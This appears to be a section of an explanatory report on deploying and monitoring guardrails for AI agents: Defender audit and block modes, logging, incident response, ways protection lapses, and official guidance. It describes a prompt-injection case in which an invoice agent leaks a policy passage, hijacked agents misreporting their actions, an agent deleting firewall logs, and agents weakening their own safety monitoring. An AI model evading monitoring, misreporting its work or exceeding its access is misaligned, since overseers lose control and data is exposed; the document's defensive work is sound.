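- **Who ran the test?** Nasr and colleagues want designers to attack their own defences, because they often know best where the weaknesses are. But a vendor also has a reason to stop looking once the results are good. Outside testers may have interests too: Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring, and Narisetty and colleagues' company builds security tools based on the approach they tested. A buyer should give more weight to a result if the testers chose the attacks themselves, were free to publish a failure,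 and released enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

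## Rolling out guardrails, watching them and responding to incidents

A guardrail that does well in tests may still make mistakes on a company's own documents and working habits. The safest way to find out is to run it on real work for a while without letting it block anything. Once blocking starts, someone has to check that the guardrail is still running and know what to do when it misses an attack.

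### Disabled, audit and block

Defender's protection for agents on employees' computers, which inspects them through hooks, has three modes. Microsoft describes their effects as follows:

| Mode | What happens to a suspicious action | What the security team gets |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | It goes ahead uninspected | Nothing |
| Audit | It goes ahead | An alert marked "Informational" |
| Block | Defender stops it and notifies the user | An alert rated from low to critical |

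In its setup guide, Microsoft recommends a rollout in four steps:

1. Turn on audit mode on a few devices where people actively use supported agents.
2. Review the alerts for one to two weeks, and send any false positives to Microsoft.
3. Extend audit mode to more groups of devices.
4. Switch groups to block mode once their alerts have proved accurate and useful.

Audit mode measures how well a guardrail works but doesn't block anything, so a real attack during the trial will go ahead. The alert is labeled "Informational", which suggests that it isn't urgent. A team that confirms such an alert should treat it as an incident, because data may already have been stolen.

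A trial should therefore start with agents that can't do much harm. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages and reducing them after failures. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says companies may want to run early experiments in office hours, when more people can watch them.

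Defender has a separate set of rules for agents that a company manages through Agent 365, and the default rule only audits. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, suggests adding a rule that blocks instead of starting in audit mode, with every protection on and every agent included. For agents on employees' computers, Scalzi advises testing on a few devices first.

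The better starting mode depends on whether blocking a legitimate action or allowing a harmful one would do more harm. Contoso's invoice agent could reasonably start in block mode, for the same reason that it should fail closed. A coding assistant that hundreds of people use all day is better suited to audit mode.

### Measuring before blocking

The number of alerts is hard to interpret without the number of tasks scanned. During the trial, the team should count the tasks and tool calls that Defender scanned, the false alarms, and the tasks those alarms would have stopped. It should also measure the delay.

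Suppose 200 employees each give a coding agent ten tasks a day, with 15 tool calls per task. With Defender's three hooks, that makes 31 scans per task, one for the request and two for each tool call. Microsoft calls the delay "minimal" but gives no figure, so assume 50 milliseconds per scan and a false positive rate of 0.02%. If the errors are independent, then for each task

delay = 31 × 0.05 s ≈ 1.6 s

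chance of a wrongful block = 1 − 0.9998³¹ ≈ 0.6%.

At that rate, about 12 of the 2,000 daily tasks are wrongly blocked. If each takes ten minutes to sort out, the company's 200 people lose a total of about two hours a day to false alarms. They also lose a total of 52 minutes a day to waiting, a delay few of them would notice. But if the checker needed a full second per scan, every task would take half a minute longer.

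Two hours a day is about 500 hours a year. Blocking would be worth that time if it prevented, say, one incident every three years that would take more than 1,500 hours to fix.

A two-week trial with 20 of these employees would cover 2,000 tasks and should produce about 12 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Even if the trial produced none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% of tasks (with 95% confidence), or three a day across the company.

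Audit mode can't show how many attacks the guardrail misses, because a missed attack raises no alert. The team has to measure that by running test attacks in a sandbox. Audit mode also doesn't show how the agent and its user would react to a block.

Microsoft asks only that alerts be accurate and actionable before a company starts blocking. A more specific set of conditions would be:

- The team has reviewed every alert from the trial, and the share of wrongly blocked tasks is below a limit it chose beforehand.
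- The guardrail catches an agreed share of the test attacks.
- Alerts reach a named person who can act on them.
- Users know how to report a false alarm and get the task done another way.

Defender helps with the last condition by showing the user what it blocked and why, both in the agent's window and in a Windows notification.

### What a log has to record

After an incident, investigators have to work out what the agent read, what it then tried to do, and why nothing stopped it. Suppose Contoso's invoice agent has sent a passage from the internal finance policy to someone posing as a supplier. A useful log entry might contain:

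| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Content read | A stored copy of the email and of the policy passage |
| Source | The sender's address and time of arrival; the policy file's name and version |
| Planned call | A reply to the sender, with its full text |
| Guardrail's verdict | Allowed because the checker did not answer; rule version 12 |
| Outcome | Sent at 14:03, confirmed by the mail server |

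The verdict should include a reason, because "allowed" could mean that the checker examined the email and found nothing wrong, or that it missed its one-second deadline and the agent went ahead. If allowing the email was a mistake, the fix is a better checker in the first case. If the checker missed its deadline, the fix is a more reliable connection, or failing closed, which means blocking the email when the checker doesn't answer in time.

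A link to the content is also not enough, because an attacker who can edit a shared file can later remove the planted text. The outcome should come from the mail server, because a planned call doesn't prove that the email was sent, and a hijacked agent may misreport its actions. ASD's ACSC recommends checking agents' reports against system logs. It also recommends a unified record of exchanges between agents, because without one nobody may be able to tell which agent made a mistake.

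The NCSC has a similar list. According to Turner, it wants transcripts of the agent's work, access logs, proxy records and network traffic, available in near real time and afterwards. Where possible, nobody should be able to alter these records.

Microsoft's products spread this information over several places. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that Defender's real-time protection for Copilot Studio agents logs their outbound tool calls in Purview, Microsoft's data governance service. Defender also collects the agents' audit logs and monitors them for suspicious activity. But a record of a tool call doesn't necessarily include the text that led to it. A separate setting, prompt evidence collection, gives Defender snippets of what users and agents exchanged, and Scalzi recommends turning it on. A company should test whether it can reconstruct a harmless task from its logs before an attack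 happens.

### Logs and privacy

A log detailed enough for an investigation contains a lot of confidential material. Outside checkers for Copilot Studio already receive chat history and tool outputs, and Microsoft leaves customers to ensure that the checker provider's terms meet the relevant standards and regulations. A complete log stores much of the same material in another place, which may also attract thieves.

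Microsoft says it redacts sensitive information from the snippets, though Scalzi repeats this with some apparent doubt. Redaction helps, but it can also remove evidence. If the software blanks out account numbers, investigators may not be able to tell whose number the agent sent.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for a short time, with access limited to a few investigators, and to keep basic facts about each call for much longer. But investigators who discover an attack late may find that the full text has already been deleted. EchoLeak, for example, became public months after Microsoft learned of it, so a customer who deleted full text after 30 days could not have searched the earlier emails for signs of it.

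### Responding to an incident

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent at any time. Turner reports that ending the agent's program may not be enough, so the NCSC also recommends having a quick way to cut its network access and its connection to the model. At Contoso, the next incoming email would start the agent again, so someone also has to turn off the trigger. Any other agents it has delegated work to need stopping too. The team should copy the logs and the agent's memory before wiping anything.

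Responding quickly matters because an agent that makes a tool call every five seconds can make 120 more calls while its owner spends ten minutes looking for the right administrator.

The company has to **revoke the agent's credentials**, because stopping the agent doesn't cancel its access keys and an attacker may have copied them. The NCSC's list of credentials to consider includes API keys, SSH keys, logged-in sessions and OAuth grants, which let one service act for a user in another. An agent with its own identity is easier to cut off, because if it was using an employee's identity, the company has to end that employee's sessions too.

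**Investigators have to find out what the agent read and sent.** They trace the harmful call back to the text that caused it, then look for every other agent that read the same text. Microsoft Defender groups related alerts into incidents and shows which programs the agent started, which helps on a single computer. For Contoso, the mail server's records matter more, because they show whether the agent sent similar replies to anyone else.

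Contoso would have to remove the poisoned content. Invicti, a security company, warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory or document store affects every later session that reads from it. The agent may have copied part of the email into customer records, shared files or backups, so Contoso would have to search them all. It should keep one copy of the planted text for testing, where the agents can't reach it.

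**Correcting the rule.** It is usually better to ask why the attack could do harm once the classifier had missed it than to teach the classifier to recognise this particular email. Contoso's agent could search the internal policy while answering an outsider, so the company should remove the agent's access to that file.

Before restarting the agent, the team should replay the incident in a sandbox, with the original text and some variations, and confirm that the corrected agent still completes its ordinary tasks. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that a company can return to one known to behave well. Returning to an earlier version works only if it also has clean memory and doesn't bring back the old rule.

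Both ASD's ACSC and the NCSC want organisations to plan for this. In earlier advice, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC asks that response plans cover agent failures, misuse and loss of control. A rehearsal would show how long the first two steps take and who has permission to carry them out.

### How protection lapses

A month without alerts may mean that nobody attacked or that the guardrail stopped working. Guardrails can fail in several ways without producing an error message that anyone is likely to see.

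The guardrail may not support the agent. Microsoft lists Cursor, Gemini CLI, ChatGPT Desktop and OpenClaw among the agents that Defender can discover. In November, Scalzi listed only four for runtime protection: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. Defender can inspect the network traffic of some agents without hooks, but this needs a second setting. The policy in Intune, Microsoft's device management product, doesn't turn that setting on, so administrators have to deploy it with a script. A company could set the policy to "Block" everywhere and still leave those agents unchecked.

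Microsoft 365 Copilot is also missing from Scalzi's list of agents that Defender's threat detection covers. Purview audits Copilot's activity, and a company can send the audit records to Sentinel, Microsoft's log analysis product, but someone has to set up the connection.

A similar problem occurs in Copilot Studio when an environment isn't connected to the outside checker. Companies divide their agents among environments, and administrators must connect the checker to each environment or group of environments. If a department creates a new environment, the checker may not examine the agents in it. Setup also involves two teams, because the administrators of Defender and of Power Platform, on which Copilot Studio runs, must enter the same application ID. The alerts also depend on the Microsoft 365 connector.

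Protection can also lapse when configuration changes. The outside checker depends on an application registration and a credential. If someone deletes either during a clean-up, the agent may lose access to the checker, and under the default setting its tool calls would then presumably go ahead unchecked. Some of Defender's features need a particular licence. While the protection for local agents is in preview, it also requires devices to be on Microsoft's Beta update channel, so moving a device back to the normal channel could end its protection.

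Instructions go out of date quickly too. An earlier version of Microsoft's setup guide said that Intune had no policy of its own for this protection, but by October Nair was explaining how to use one.

Regular checks catch most of these lapses. Once a day, software outside the agent can submit a harmless test item that the guardrail should always flag, and warn the team if no alert arrives. The team can also compare the agents in its inventory with those that have sent events in the past week.

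### Settings the agent can change

An agent on an employee's computer runs with that employee's privileges, so it can probably change any setting the employee could change without an administrator's password. These settings can include ones that restrict the agent, as the 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode showed.

Tamper protection keeps an agent from changing guardrail settings. Microsoft applies it to Defender's runtime protection setting, so a hijacked agent that tried to switch the setting from block to disabled should fail, even if the user had approved the command without reading it.

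Tamper protection covers only what it is applied to. Hooks run only when the agent's own software calls them, so the agent must also be unable to edit the files that tell its software to call them. Tamper protection also doesn't help if an authorised administrator turns the guardrail off for urgent work and forgets to turn it back on.

Agents' access to logs also needs to be restricted. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. ASD's ACSC recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

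Agents can weaken guardrails even when no attacker is involved. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of agents that had weakened their own safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions.

### Official and professional guidance

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes two that are relevant to running agents. The newer, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), appeared in August and covers applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the list's first three risks as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency, which means giving an agent more power or freedom than it needs.

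For this edition, OWASP compared experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection stayed in first place, although the incident data alone gave less support for that ranking. According to Invicti, OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which defences reduce the number of recorded incidents. This is plausible but hard to test, because unnoticed attacks would also lower the count. Better company logs would help to settle the question.

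The other list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, dates from December 2025 and covers agents that plan and act across a whole workflow. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) took over the Agent Control Standard, which it says extends its guidance towards enforcement while an agent runs. Steve Wilson, who founded the list for language models, advises companies to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable limits on what it can access and do.

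NIST is at an earlier stage. In January, NIST (2026) published a request from its AI centre, CAISI, for information on how to secure agents and measure their security. In February it launched an initiative to develop technical standards for agents, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Neither step gives companies instructions. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the initiative may lead to guidance that influences purchasing requirements and perhaps regulators' expectations.

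The NCSC's advice is the most practical of the three. The agency published it on 20 August 2026 and will replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC asks organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing controls, to name the people responsible for the agent, and to deny it network access by default where possible. The agency also warns that an agent may lose important instructions when software compresses a long context, so those instructions may need repeating. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, calls the advice "practical rules", but it is not binding.

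ASD's ACSC and its partners, including the NCSC, go further and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data. Taken literally, that would rule out Contoso's invoice agent and most workplace copilots. Companies are not following this advice, but it suggests that these agencies have little confidence in current controls.

Binding duties come mainly from data protection law, industry rules and contracts. They generally apply whether an agent or an employee caused the harm. The UK GDPR, for example, requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The report must describe, where possible, what kinds of data and roughly how many people were involved. A company will have trouble giving these details if its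 logs don't show what its agent read and sent.
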